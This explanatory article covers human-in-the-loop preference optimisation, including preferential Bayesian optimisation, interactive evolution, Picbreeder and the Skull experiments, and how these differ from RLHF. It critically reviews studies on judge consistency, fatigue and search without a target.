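# Optimising against human preference judgements without reinforcement learning

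## What it means to optimise against human preferences without reinforcement learning

Preference-based optimisation searches for a better design or output when the only test of "better" is the judgement of a person who sees, hears or tries the alternatives. Engineers and designers use it to tune pictures, hearing aids, exoskeletons that help people walk, and prompts for language models. *Constrained Preferential Bayesian Optimization and Its Application in Banner Ad Design* (2025) describes the people as acting as the objective function, the quantity that an ordinary optimiser would calculate itself. Most of this optimisation uses one of two families of methods. In interactive evolution, a person decides which designs reproduce, and the computer supplies variation. In preferential Bayesian optimisation, the computer fits a probability model to the person's choices and uses it to pick what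 to show next.

A photo's owner wants to make it look right by adjusting five sliders: brightness, contrast, saturation, colour temperature and tint. There is no formula a computer could use to tell when it looks right. With only eleven positions per slider, there are 161,051 versions of the photo, and looking at each for ten seconds would take her nearly 450 hours. She is the judge, the person whose preferences guide the search. The parameter space is the set of all possible combinations of slider settings, and each version of the photo she sees is a candidate.

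### Once round the loop

Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) built a loop for these five sliders in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*. In their study, which they wrote up in 2022, 180 people adjusted three photos each, and another 180 did the same kind of task with text summaries.

The program first generates candidates. For the first four rounds it has little information, so it takes settings from a Sobol sequence, which spreads points evenly over the parameter space. A judge then answers a question about the candidates. The simplest question is which of two versions the judge prefers, though Ou and colleagues also tried ratings and rankings. From a comparison, the program records only which setting won, not by how much. Judges could also tick "I don't know". In the comparison and ranking versions, the researchers discarded those answers and ties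 because their optimiser could not represent either.

The program then fits a Gaussian process, a probability model over functions that gives an estimate and an uncertainty at every point of the parameter space. From the fifth round on, it uses this model to pick new candidates with an acquisition rule, a formula that scores possible questions. Such rules typically balance settings that already look good against settings where the model's estimates are still uncertain. The judge could stop as soon as she was satisfied, and the program ended the task after 20 rounds if she had not. Being satisfied means only that she has found a version she likes, and there may be a better one in a part of the parameter space she never saw.

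Interactive evolution uses the same loop but doesn't need a model of the judge's taste, though some systems add one. The judge marks her favourites, the program mixes their settings or changes them slightly at random, and the results form the next generation. Takagi (2018), in *Three Research Directions of Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, defines the method by its use of subjective human evaluation inside the optimisation loop, and notes the drawback that the person gets tired and the computer doesn't. An ordinary optimiser can easily evaluate 10,000 candidates, but nobody will judge that many versions of a holiday photo, so much of the research in both families aims to ask fewer questions.

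### What the search assumes about the judge

Koyama, Sato and Goto (2020), in *Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization*, write the photo task as a maximisation problem. Scale each of the n sliders to run from 0 to 1, and suppose there is a function g that gives every setting x a score for how much the judge likes it. The task is then to find

x* = arg max g(x), for x in [0, 1]ⁿ.

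They call g the goodness function. The more general name is latent utility, an unobserved score assumed to lie behind the judge's choices. The owner of the photo can't write g down either, and she usually has no idea what it looks like until she has seen some of the possibilities. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2017) also assumes that the objective can only be observed indirectly. When the judge picks version A over version B, the program treats this as evidence that g(A) > g(B).

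Whether such a function exists depends on two properties of the judge's preferences, completeness and transitivity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sets out. Completeness means having a preference between any two options, where "equally good" counts as an answer. Transitivity means that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If a judge's preferences over a finite set of candidates have both properties, one can assign numbers to the candidates so that the preferred one has the higher number. If either property fails, no assignment of numbers reproduces her preferences exactly.

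Both can fail in ordinary life. The owner may compare a warm, soft version of her photo with a cool, crisp one and be unable to say which she likes better, without feeling that they are equal. Looking longer sometimes settles the matter, but sometimes she can't weigh their different merits against each other, and a forced answer is then close to random.

Transitivity can fail mildly or seriously. A mild failure occurs with a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbours, so each cup is as good as the next, yet the first and the last are plainly different. Small steps on a slider have the same effect. A latent utility g can still describe these judgements if the judge prefers A to B only when g(A) − g(B) exceeds a threshold, the just-noticeable difference. The serious failure is a cycle. The encyclopedia's example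 has three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. Box 1 beats box 2 because its red ball is nicer and the others are equally attractive, box 2 beats box 3 on the green ball, and box 3 beats box 1 on the blue. Each choice is sensible, but no utilities assigned to the three boxes can match all three choices. Photographs might produce a similar cycle if the sky decides one comparison and the skin tones the next.

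Suppose the program shows the owner a pair she saw ten minutes ago, and she now picks the other version. The two may have been so close that she answered half at random. This is noise, random variation in answers while the underlying preference stays the same. Or she may have gone off strong colours after seeing a dozen versions. This is drift, a change in the preference itself or in the standard she applies. One reversed answer looks the same in both cases, but the remedies conflict. Asking more questions and pooling the answers helps against noise, but under drift it mixes answers about her old taste with answers about her current one.

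Ou and colleagues complain that researchers usually treat a reversed choice as noise without examining it from the judge's point of view. Koyama and colleagues explicitly assume that g doesn't change during the task. They also expect drift to affect comparisons little, because a judge who compares options doesn't have to keep a private rating scale steady. That seems right about drift in the scale, but it doesn't cover changes in what the judge wants, which Ou and colleagues point out can happen with comparisons too.

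The most direct way to assess a judge's consistency would be to repeat questions and measure test–retest agreement, the share of repeated questions that the judge answers the same way. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared pairs of chatbot answers and repeated comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 cases, and in 17 of the 29 cases where their original preference had been slight. Random choices would match half the time. The sample is tiny and the material is text, so these figures don't carry over to photographs, but they give a rough sense of how inconsistent judges can be. Few researchers check for this. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count of papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics, in which 56 out of more than 80,000 reported test–retest reliability.

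*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes transitivity as another test of stability, which checks for contradictions among answers to different questions and so needs no repeats. The proposal is theoretical, with no experiment to support it. The two tests can also disagree. The buyer of ornaments, for example, would give the same three answers every day, which is perfect test–retest agreement, but those answers are circular and so fail the transitivity test.

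### A preference and a choice

When the owner clicks on the left-hand photo, the click is a choice, and her liking that photo better is a preference. On the view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls mentalist, a preference is a state of mind and a choice is an action. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed dropping the mental part and defining preferences by choices, but economists have mostly not gone that far. The distinction between preference and choice has practical consequences for anyone running a search.

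A person's choices depend on her beliefs as well as her preferences. The owner may click on the brighter version because she expects the printer to darken it, although she prefers the other on her screen. A choice can also depend on what else is on offer. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a dinner guest declines the last apple in the bowl out of politeness, but takes the apple when there is also an orange. A program that treated her choices as preferences would record both that she prefers nothing to an apple and that she prefers an apple to nothing.

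A more radical view, which the encyclopedia traces to Payne, Bettman and Johnson, is that people construct their overall preferences when asked for them, and that how the question is put influences the result. If that is true of photographs, the owner has no finished g in her head for the search to uncover, and the order of the candidates partly determines which picture she ends up preferring. The loop could still leave her with a picture she is glad to have, but it would be harder to claim that she had wanted it all along.

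### Where reinforcement learning begins

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by trial and error. An agent observes the state of its environment, acts, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a model fitted to people's answers instead of a hand-written function. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes two alternating phases, fitting this reward model and then training the policy on its rewards. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), for instance, a person compares two short stretches of an agent's behaviour.

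For the photo, RLHF would mean training a program that looks at a picture and decides how to edit it next. The slider search trains no such program and instead uses the owner's judgements directly to find five numbers for one photo. Kaufmann and colleagues restrict their survey to methods in which the human need not be present continuously and the agent never has to wait for an answer, whereas the slider search cannot continue until the owner answers. Judgements can also enter an ordinary fitting procedure, as in direct preference optimisation. *Japanese Handwriting Generation Based on Human Preference Feedback Using Direct Preference Optimization* (Kuwata et al., 2026) describes this method as tuning a model with a single loss on preference data and no explicit reward model.

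The boundary is less clear than this suggests, partly because the methods on both sides model people's answers in nearly the same way. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) compares the two models. In RLHF, the probability that a person prefers A to B is a logistic function of the difference between two rewards, while in preferential Bayesian optimisation it is a cumulative Gaussian function of the difference between two latent utilities. Both functions are S-shaped and equal one half when the scores are equal. The paper then merges the methods by adding an acquisition rule to the RLHF loop to select more informative questions. On a ten-dimensional test function, with answers generated by a formula, the merged method finished, while the standard preferential search ran out of memory after 650 comparisons.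 That limit matters much less for a single judge than for a large pool of them, because someone judging edits of their own photo won't answer 650 questions.

The line is even less clear for language models, because one can treat a chatbot's answer as a long series of actions, one per word fragment, or as a single action with a single verdict. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the second description turns RLHF into a duelling bandit, a problem in which one repeatedly picks options to compare and learns from which wins. *DT-PBO* (2025) distinguishes classical duelling bandits, which track win probabilities among a finite set of options, from preferential Bayesian optimisation, which models a latent utility.

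Some methods can be classed both as direct search over designs and as policy training. *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback* (2023) presents an algorithm that works only from rankings of candidates, and uses a person's rankings to improve the details of pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion. This is a direct search over designs, but Kaufmann and colleagues list a later version of the work among the ways of training a policy from preferences. Researchers also use evolutionary algorithms to search for policies as well as designs. A workable test is to call a method reinforcement learning if the judgements become a reward that some policy then learns to earn.

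### One judge, a population, or many favourites

Only the photo owner's taste matters, and all the evidence about it must come from her in the few minutes before she loses patience. This is the case where it matters most to learn a lot from few questions.

A magazine choosing a picture for its readers has to deal with differences in their preferences. Koyama and Igarashi (2018), in *Computational Design with Crowds*, asked paid online workers which of two versions of a photo would be better in a magazine or a product advertisement. Fatigue hardly matters here because each worker does little. They collected 2,000 comparisons for four dollars, through 200 tasks of ten comparisons at two cents a task. However, they explicitly assume that the crowd shares a "general" preference with only small individual variation. If half the readers like warm pictures and half like cool ones, the compromise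 may please neither half. A group's preferences can also be cyclic. Suppose one reader ranks three versions A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Each reader's preferences are transitive, yet two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox, and it means that a group can lack a latent utility even when every member has one.

A designer at the start of a project may want twenty different pictures that she likes, but a search for the maximum of g will give her twenty nearly identical ones. In this case it is more useful to learn the rough shape of g everywhere, which Koyama and Igarashi call estimation, as opposed to maximisation. One of their tools generates 2,000 random settings and displays the nine with the highest estimated scores. This gives the user several starting points, although they may be similar because the tool selects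 them only by score.

Drift also has a different meaning in what Koyama and colleagues call exploratory design, where the goal starts loose and may change during the search. Someone whose taste has changed by the end may still have got exactly what she wanted. Interactive evolution suits this kind of search, and its best-known early example is Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, branching figures that a person breeds on a screen. A fair way to test such a search is to count how many different things the judge likes at the end, since the score of the best one alone is not very informative.

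## Breeding designs by picking favourites

Interactive evolution treats a photo's settings as genes. The owner picks the versions she likes and breeds new ones from them, without having to adjust sliders or explain her choices.

### One generation, step by step

1. The program writes each candidate as a list of numbers, its genotype. For the photo, the list holds the five slider settings, each between 0 and 1. In the first generation the numbers are random.
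2. It renders every list as a picture and puts the pictures on the screen together.
3. The owner clicks on the ones she likes, or gives each one a score.
4. The program takes two favourites as parents and makes a child by crossover. In a simple version it tosses a coin for each slider to decide which parent the setting comes from. Parents with settings (0.6, 0.3, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.7, 0.2, 0.6, 0.5) might have the child (0.6, 0.7, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5).
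5. Mutation adds a small random number to some of the child's settings, so the third might go from 0.2 to 0.27.
6. When there are enough children to fill the screen, they become the next generation and the program goes back to step 2.

Crossover can combine the brightness of one favourite with the warmth of another, while mutation supplies settings that neither parent had.

In step 3, the user can either click on favourites or score every picture. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001), a survey of about 250 papers, calls the clicking version simulated breeding. Scoring makes the search more powerful because the program can favour the best parents over the merely acceptable ones, but it is also more tiring.

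### Biomorphs and evolved equations

Dawkins's biomorphs, from *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), evolve by selection and mutation alone. As Takagi describes them, the genes are the number and angles of the branches in an L-system, a set of rules that draws a plant-like figure by repeating a branching step. A person picks a figure, the program draws mutated copies, and the person picks again. Because the rules repeat, changing one gene affects the figure in many places. Dawkins bred several insect-like figures this way.

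The genotype of Karl Sims's evolved images (1991) is a formula that gives the colour of each pixel. Sims bred the formulas by genetic programming, which writes a formula as a tree of operations and usually does crossover by swapping branches between two trees. Takagi explains the mechanics with SBART, a similar downloadable program. Its trees contain operations such as addition, powers, sine, logarithm and minimum, and end in constants or the pixel's position, written as the triple (x, y, 0). Each formula therefore returns three numbers, which SBART uses as hue, lightness and saturation. It folds numbers outside −1 to 1 back into that range, so 1.3 becomes 0.7. Replacing the 0 in the triple with time turns the picture into a film. The user chooses parents from 20 pictures, and SBART breeds the next 20.

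A biomorph or a photo has a fixed set of genes, but a formula can grow, so a program that breeds formulas can produce kinds of pictures that nobody thought to provide a slider for. However, it's hard to steer towards anything in particular.

### A target that only the judge can see

Takagi explains the division of labour between person and computer with two spaces. The computer searches the parameter space. The judge works in what he calls a psychological space, where the position of a candidate is the impression it makes on her. She has a target there, and she scores a candidate by how far its impression falls from the target. In symbols, let φ(x) be the impression made by settings x, and let t be the target. The latent utility is then

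g(x) = −‖φ(x) − t‖.

The program receives only the judge's rough reports of the distance and has no access to φ or t. Takagi prefers this to modelling the judge's taste first and then optimising against the model, because he thinks personal preferences are hard to model perfectly.

The account suits a witness trying to reconstruct a suspect's face, but it is less convincing for someone breeding biomorphs, who may have no target until an appealing creature appears.

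*System Optimization Without Numerical Target* (Takagi, 1996) reports a test of whether people can reach a target by picking favourites. Three people bred sound filters to repair distorted speech. Thirty-two listeners then compared the distorted recording with the output of nine filters, taken from generations 10, 20 and 40 of each person's search. All nine were significantly better than the distorted speech, so the improvement wasn't just the breeders' bias towards their own work. Distorted speech is an easy baseline to beat, though, and the test didn't compare the generations with one another.

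Breeding had more mixed results against manual adjustment in a task that Takagi describes, where people set three lights to give a computer-drawn woman a particular look. It helped designers with little or no experience but gave experienced designers no significant advantage. They already knew what they wanted and could set the lights quickly by hand.

### How many judgements a person will give

Takagi puts the usual limit at 10 to 20 generations, after which the judge is too tired to go on. Each generation is also small, because the candidates have to fit on a screen or, if they are sounds, in the judge's memory.

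A run with 16 candidates in each of 15 generations requires 240 judgements, or 40 minutes at ten seconds each. The photo's owner would see about 0.15% of its 161,051 possible versions. If she only clicks on her favourites, she gives fewer answers but still has to look at all 240 pictures.

Some tasks need far fewer judgements. Takagi reports an experiment in which children chose among moving Lego robots, nine per generation, and got interesting movements after five to seven generations, or at most 63 judgements. Evolutionary algorithms tend to improve quickly at the start, and someone who wants an interesting robot will accept many different ones.

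### How much inconsistency the search can take

In Takagi's account, both the judge's target and her estimate of the distance to it can fluctuate, but he reports that this has little influence on the search. According to the Japanese version of *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2002), the main reason is that the search only needs a rough answer. Candidates that the judge can't tell apart are equally good for her purposes, so the optimum is a region of the parameter space, not a single point. The survey gives the example of a search for a blend of five kinds of coffee bean that would taste like a given coffee. The search succeeded once three professional tasters couldn't tell the two apart, whatever the exact proportions.

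This is a good argument for small errors, because an owner who can barely tell two photos apart loses almost nothing by picking the worse one. It's weaker for a careless click that discards a clearly better photo, since a population of 16 may contain no other like it.

The claim is broader than the simulations behind it. In *Improvement of Input Interface for Interactive Genetic Algorithms and its Evaluation*, one of three papers the survey cites for the claim, Takagi, Ohya and Ohsaki (1996) first measured how inconsistent one person's scores were. This person scored three sets of 20 drawn faces five times, in shuffled order, and the spread of the five scores for the same face gave the size of the fluctuation. The researchers then replaced the person with a formula, added random errors of that size to its scores, and ran the search with a fine scale and with coarse scales of 3 to 15 levels.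 The choice of scale made little difference over the first 20 generations, with correlations of at least 0.99 between the fine-scale and coarse-scale results.

The researchers used the noisy runs to compare scales, and the results support the conclusion that a coarse scale does little extra harm when the judge is inconsistent. They also ran the search without noise but gave no figure for how much the noise itself slowed it down.

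The simulation also left out drift. The target stayed fixed and the errors were random with no trend, although a judge's standards should become vaguer as she tires, according to the paper's introduction. The results can reasonably be read as showing that fluctuating ratings hardly matter in searches of 10 to 20 generations, if the errors are random and about the size of one person's. They don't show that the search would work as well if a judge changed her mind halfway through.

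### Getting more from a tired judge

One way to reduce the user's effort is to have the computer predict some of the scores. Kamalian, Yeh and colleagues (2006) tried this in *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, on the design of a vibrating part for a micromachine. Four simple rules in fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth, predicted a user's score correctly 77% of the time on average. They equate this with a 51% reduction in human effort, but that figure doesn't measure how much the wrong predictions harm the design. Four machine-learning classifiers did well in validation but were less accurate than the rules on test data from users, because people scored the designs so differently.

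Scores are also hard to predict because judges tend to score each design relative to the others in its generation. The photo owner may give a picture 3 out of 5 in one generation and 2 in the next because the other pictures have improved, even though her preferences haven't changed. Wang, Wang and Takagi (2006) point out in *User Fatigue Reduction by an Absolute Rating Data-trained Predictor in IEC* that these relative scores act as noise for a program learning to predict them.

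*New Types of IEC Applications and Latest Research on Reducing User Fatigue* (Takagi, 2008) describes a way to correct for shifts in a user's scoring between generations. The program copies one or more candidates into the next generation and compares their old and new scores. If a copied picture falls from 3 to 2, the program adds one point to every score in the new generation. Predictors trained on corrected scores did better than those trained on raw scores, although errors build up with each correction. If only one picture is copied, a random slip in its second score would shift all the scores in the new generation, so it seems safer to copy several.

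Until a program has learned a new user's taste, it can use models of earlier users' tastes. Takagi reports small preliminary tests which suggested that this is worthwhile for micromachines and lighting, where people were expected to judge alike, but not for logos, where taste is more personal.

Takagi reports that tests with people found no significant reduction in fatigue from two techniques that had looked good in simulation. In one, the program displayed candidates roughly in order of their predicted scores, so that the judge would only have to compare neighbours. The other fitted a smooth curve to the scores and used its peak as a new candidate, which sped up the early generations.

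Coarser scales have better evidence from people. Takagi and colleagues asked 18 people to breed drawn faces over three generations with each interface. When the faces appeared one at a time, people found it significantly easier to score them on 5 levels than on 196. Ten people then tried a combined method, in which they gave rough scores first and fine-tuned them after the program had sorted the faces, and found it easier still. Ohsaki, Takagi and Ohya (1998) also concluded that coarse scales reduce stress without making convergence significantly worse in practical use. However, three generations is a short trial, and the difficulty of scoring is only one reason long sessions are tiring.

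Besides scoring designs, judges can protect the parts they like. In a face-reconstruction system that Takagi describes, users could lock a feature that already looked right, such as the eyes, so that crossover and mutation did not change it. Each round took 30% longer, but the whole search took less time and the final face was significantly closer to the target.

When a formula can measure part of the quality, the person can skip evaluating most generations. In *Reduced Human Fatigue Interactive Evolutionary Computation for Micromachine Design*, Kamalian, Zhang and colleagues (2005) ran a conventional algorithm and asked the user for an evaluation only every few generations. In a test with 13 users, this produced significantly better resonators than the algorithm alone. The photo owner couldn't use this method because she has no formula to score candidates between her evaluations.

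### Breeding by paired comparisons

Another remedy is to change the algorithm so that the judge never has to consider more than two candidates at once. Differential evolution does this naturally. Each candidate r in the population faces one challenger per generation. To make it, the program takes three candidates a, b and c from the population and calculates a mutant

m = a + F(b − c),

where F sets the size of the step. The challenger takes each of its settings from m with probability C, and otherwise from r. The judge compares r with the challenger, and the winner keeps the place in the population. As the candidates become more alike, b − c shrinks and the steps get smaller, so the search becomes finer without anyone adjusting it.

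*Paired Comparisons-based Interactive Differential Evolution* (Takagi and Pallez, 2009) tested the idea on simulated judges. The judge's taste was a landscape with four overlapping peaks, in 3, 5, 7 or 10 dimensions, and each population had 16 candidates. Differential evolution became significantly better than three interactive genetic algorithms after about 10 generations in three dimensions, but only after about 40 in the harder tasks. The paper puts the practical limit at 10 to 20 generations, perhaps 30, so on the harder tasks a real judge would have stopped before the advantage appeared, though the paper presents the result as a clear win. The method's remaining advantage is that comparing two things is easier than comparing sixteen, especially with sounds, which can't be played side by side. The simulated judges also made no random errors, so the experiment didn't test how the method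 copes with inconsistency.

In *An Adaptive Method for Target Curve Selection* (Ravizza, Villegas and colleagues, 2025), 24 students used a version of this method to search for the headphone sound they liked best. Each candidate was a curve that raised or lowered ten frequency bands by up to 3 decibels. Each student made about 40 comparisons over eight generations of five curves, which took 31.5 minutes on average, including a final round of ratings. Students answered on a sliding scale from "A is better" to "B is better", but the algorithm used only which side they favoured.

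The average spread among the five curves fell steadily, from 1.72 to 0.98 decibels. (Elsewhere the paper gives 1.85 and 0.99.) Ravizza and colleagues take this as a sign of convergence, because they reason that inconsistent answers would keep the mutations as large at the end as at the start. But the fall seems to be poor evidence that listeners had consistent preferences, because the pool loses variety even if the listener chooses at random. A successful challenger takes most of its settings, give or take a small step, from other curves in the pool. With the study's values of F = 0.2 and C = 0.7, random choices would replace each band of each curve with probability 0.35 per generation. A rough calculation for a pool of five then gives a final spread of around 60% of the original, close to the reported 57%.

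In the more informative follow-up test, 22 people rated the best-ranked bred curve at 3.74 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.51 for the curve at the centre of the search range. The difference is small but statistically significant. There may have been little room for improvement, because the central curve came from an earlier study of which headphone curves people preferred.

### Breeding inside an image generator

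All of these searches depend on how the designer encodes the candidates. Five sliders can't turn a photo of one shoe into a photo of another, while evolved formulas can produce almost any image but are hard to steer towards a shoe. Bontrager, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Interactive Evolution*, found a compromise by breeding the inputs of a neural network that generates images.

The researchers used a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images, another learns to distinguish them from real ones, and both improve as they train against each other. After training, the first network turns a list of random numbers, called latent variables, into a plausible image of whatever it was trained on. Similar lists usually give similar images, and a list halfway between two others tends to give an image with qualities of both, so the latent variables are well suited to serve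 as genes. The researchers trained separate networks on shoes, faces and chairs, with 20 latent variables each.

The screen shows 20 images, and the user selects any number of them. The program builds the next generation from mutated copies of the selected images, crossovers between them, and a couple of random new images that add fresh features. A control at the bottom of the screen sets the strength of mutation. Repeated crossover and mutation produce lists unlike those the network was trained on, which is probably why the images developed more flaws the longer people bred them.

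Sixteen volunteers tried to recreate a shoe and a face, with at least ten generations for each. They rated their success at 3.8 out of 5 for shoes and 2.2 for faces. The two tasks weren't equally hard. The target shoe came from the system's own generator, so the generator could certainly produce it, whereas volunteers could choose any public-domain face or their own.

Afterwards each volunteer saw all their selections in random order and picked the best. Bontrager and colleagues recorded how far into the search that image had appeared, on a scale from near 0 (the beginning) to 1 (the end). The average was 0.79 for faces, so people generally preferred their later faces even with the order hidden. For shoes it was 0.56. Choosing at random from ten equally represented generations would give 0.55, which fits the researchers' impression that the shoes had stopped changing early and people were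 guessing among near-identical pictures. This shuffled choice is an easy and sensible check on any search of this kind, though it measures whether the judge thinks the images improved, not whether they became more like the target.

The volunteers also described how they chose. Only about a quarter selected the images closest overall to the target, as Takagi's account assumes. More than half collected traits, keeping one face for its hair and another for its profile, and waiting for crossover to combine them. Two people worked on one trait at a time, breeding from it until a second one appeared.

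A trait collector may select a face that looks nothing like the target because she needs its hairstyle. Interactive evolution can make good use of that click, since it only has to pass on the face's genes. A program that took every click as a sign of higher latent utility would wrongly rate the whole face as closer to what she wants.

Many volunteers wanted a way to keep their best images unchanged. Without one, mutation could destroy a good face, and Bontrager and colleagues thought this made people more cautious about exploring. Others asked for fresh random images whenever the current ones offered nothing new. Users of the website Picbreeder get around that problem by starting from images other people have already bred.

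## Searches shared by many people

One person breeding pictures often gets tired before anything good appears. A group can keep going for much longer, but a shared search needs a way to handle disagreement among its members. On the website Picbreeder, people who disagree take the same picture in different directions. DarwinTunes, a project for breeding music, pooled its listeners' ratings. Psychologists have developed a method in which each person's answer decides whether a shared design changes before the next person sees it.

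### Continuing other people's pictures

Picbreeder opened in August 2007. A user breeds pictures in the usual way, 15 to a screen, until she has one worth publishing. Anyone can then branch a published picture by breeding from a copy of it. The original stays on the site, so two people who want different things from it can each breed their own version. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011), the main account of the project, reports that users had published over 7,000 pictures from over 140,000 generations.

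Each picture comes from its own small neural network, a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN). The network takes a point's coordinates x and y and its distance d from the centre, and returns the point's hue, saturation and brightness. Running it for every point draws the picture. Its units calculate functions such as the sine, which repeats, and the bell-shaped Gaussian, which is symmetrical. A Gaussian unit that calculates e^(−x²) has the same value at x = 0.4 and x = −0.4. If the rest of the network uses x only through that unit, the left half of the picture will mirror the right.

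The NEAT algorithm (neuroevolution of augmenting topologies) breeds the networks. It starts with very small networks and mutates them by changing connection strengths or adding units and connections. Pictures can therefore gain detail over many generations, and anyone who branches a picture inherits its detail. In one example, a user took 40 generations to breed a landscape from a random start. Branching from an existing landscape produced a new one in 14 generations, because the shoreline and skyline were already there.

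On average, a published picture took 20 generations in its own session and 151 in total, including the earlier sessions it descended from. Of the 763 pictures in the site's top-rated category, fewer than 2% had a history short enough for one person to complete before tiring. Secretan and colleagues take this as evidence that branching led to a deeper exploration of the possible pictures. Branching did lengthen lineages, but it's less clear that longer lineages made better pictures, since most pictures on the site had long ones. Among pictures with at least one rating, the correlation between total generations and average rating was only 0.088.

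The ratings provide a better argument for keeping every picture. Top-rated pictures had 0.37 top-rated children on average, compared with 0.09 for pictures in general, so a picture's popularity helped predict its success as a parent. But most top-rated pictures had parents that were not top-rated themselves, so the site would have lost those parents if it had kept only its popular pictures.

Secretan and colleagues report that Picbreeder had received almost 90,000 visits, but most visitors showed little interest in breeding pictures, and only about 500 people had registered. Ten users produced more than half of the top-rated pictures. One person published over 2,500 pictures, about a third of the collection, and the researchers contributed another 827. They suspect that such a site needs a larger core of users, and they concede that interactive evolution cannot match expert artists. The collection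 is weaker evidence about crowds than its size suggests, because much of it shows what a few enthusiasts can do with a good archive.

Branching also requires very little consistency from users. They don't have to agree with one another, and someone whose taste has changed can go back to an earlier picture and start again from there. But branching doesn't show what the users collectively prefer, so it would be little help to a magazine that needs one cover.

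### The Skull, and attempts to breed it again

One of Picbreeder's best-known pictures is the Skull, which emerged after 74 generations. Its ancestors include pictures that look like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Left-right symmetry appeared between generations 20 and 36, and a face with eyes and a mouth came before anything resembling a skull. Users seem to have picked these pictures for their own appeal, since nothing about a doughnut suggests that it would lead to a skull. At 15 pictures per generation, the lineage amounts to 1,110 pictures, not counting any branches that users abandoned.

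Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether the same algorithm could find such pictures deliberately. They chose six Picbreeder images as targets and replaced the human judges with a formula that scored each candidate by its similarity to the target. The formula compares n features of the two images, namely the grey level of each pixel and the change in grey level between neighbouring pixels. If a feature has the value cᵢ in the candidate and tᵢ in the target, the error and the fitness are

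err = (1/n) Σ (1 − e^(−5|cᵢ − tᵢ|)), fitness = 1 − err².

A perfect copy has a fitness of 1, and the researchers counted anything above 0.75 as a success. They ran the search 20 times for each target, with 150 candidates per generation and up to 30,000 generations, so a full run evaluated 4.5 million pictures.

| Target | Original network | New network | Original generations | New generations | Successful runs out of 20 |
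|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 6 functions, 5 connections | 19.5 functions, 23.4 connections | 1 | 3,774 | 14 |
| Crescent | 7 functions, 7 connections | 20.3 functions, 26.4 connections | 12 | 3,500 | 11 |
| Eye | 10 functions, 16 connections | 18 functions, 24 connections | 12 | 4,840 | 1 |
| Warp | 9 functions, 12 connections | none | 5 | none | 0 |
| Butterfly | 25 functions, 75 connections | none | 90 | none | 0 |
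| Skull | 23 functions, 57 connections | none | 74 | none | 0 |

The figures for the new searches are averages over the successful runs. Even when the algorithm reached a simple target, it usually needed a network two to four times as large as the original. The scoring formula was of some use, because 19 out of 20 runs reached the simplest target when the researchers supplied the right network structure and left only five connection strengths to find.

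Woolley and Stanley attribute the failures to the fact that a picture's early ancestors often look nothing like it. The original Eye's ancestors didn't resemble an eye for about the first seven generations, so a search that rewards similarity to the Eye would have discarded them. The one successful run instead went through pictures that looked more and more like the target. It improved the image piece by piece, and each improvement tended to add a little structure to the network.

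They attribute the failures to complexity, saying that simpler images could be reproduced but more complex ones could not. The Warp doesn't fit this explanation well. A user had bred it in five generations, and its network was smaller than the Eye's, but all 20 attempts to reproduce it failed. The size of the network and the length of the original search therefore don't fully explain why a picture was hard to find again.

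### How much the failed searches prove

Nobody set out to breed the Skull, and Woolley and Stanley chose it as a target only after it had appeared. Its appearance therefore doesn't show that searching without a target is a better way to find it. Similarly, any 13-card hand dealt from a shuffled pack had a chance of about one in 635 billion, but that doesn't make dealing without a target a better way to get that hand. The Skull is one of thousands of published pictures, and different users would presumably have found different ones. Woolley and Stanley say that re-evolving the Skull from scratch is virtually impossible for a person too.

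They reply that Picbreeder's real achievement is to keep producing interesting pictures, and that researchers should judge evolutionary algorithms by this instead of by their ability to hit the same target repeatedly. This seems right for a designer who would be happy with any of many pictures, but it doesn't help someone who needs a specific one, such as a skull.

A second weakness is that the experiment both introduced a target and removed the people. Someone who wants an eye might recognise the beginnings of one in a curve that scores badly pixel by pixel. Many of Bontrager and colleagues' volunteers searched for faces by collecting traits in this way. Woolley and Stanley argue that a better measure of similarity would make matters worse, because it would penalise the unfamiliar-looking ancestors more heavily. That may be true of overall similarity, but a person collecting useful parts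 isn't judging the whole image.

No experiment has given one group of people a target picture, let another group breed whatever they liked, and compared the results. The closest thing to evidence is the observation that people who come to Picbreeder with a particular picture in mind often get frustrated, which supports Woolley and Stanley only informally.

In a follow-up paper, *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, Woolley and Stanley (2013) acknowledge that the interpretation of these results has been controversial. They put a person back into the search, this time to breed neural networks that steer a simulated robot through a maze full of dead ends. The user picked out promising behaviours on a screen and could then request ordinary offspring, a short automatic search for descendants that behaved in new ways, or direct optimisation.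 This combination outperformed an automatic search for novelty by a factor of three to four, and was eight to ten times faster in elapsed time, including the time the person took.

These mazes do have a goal, so the result is evidence against one way of using a goal, which is to reward a candidate for every step that brings it closer. In a maze with dead ends, the right route sometimes leads away from the exit. A person can tolerate that for a while if the behaviour looks promising. However, the mazes were built to defeat a search that rewards closeness, and adjusting a photo's brightness with a slider may involve no such traps.

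### Two skulls with different insides

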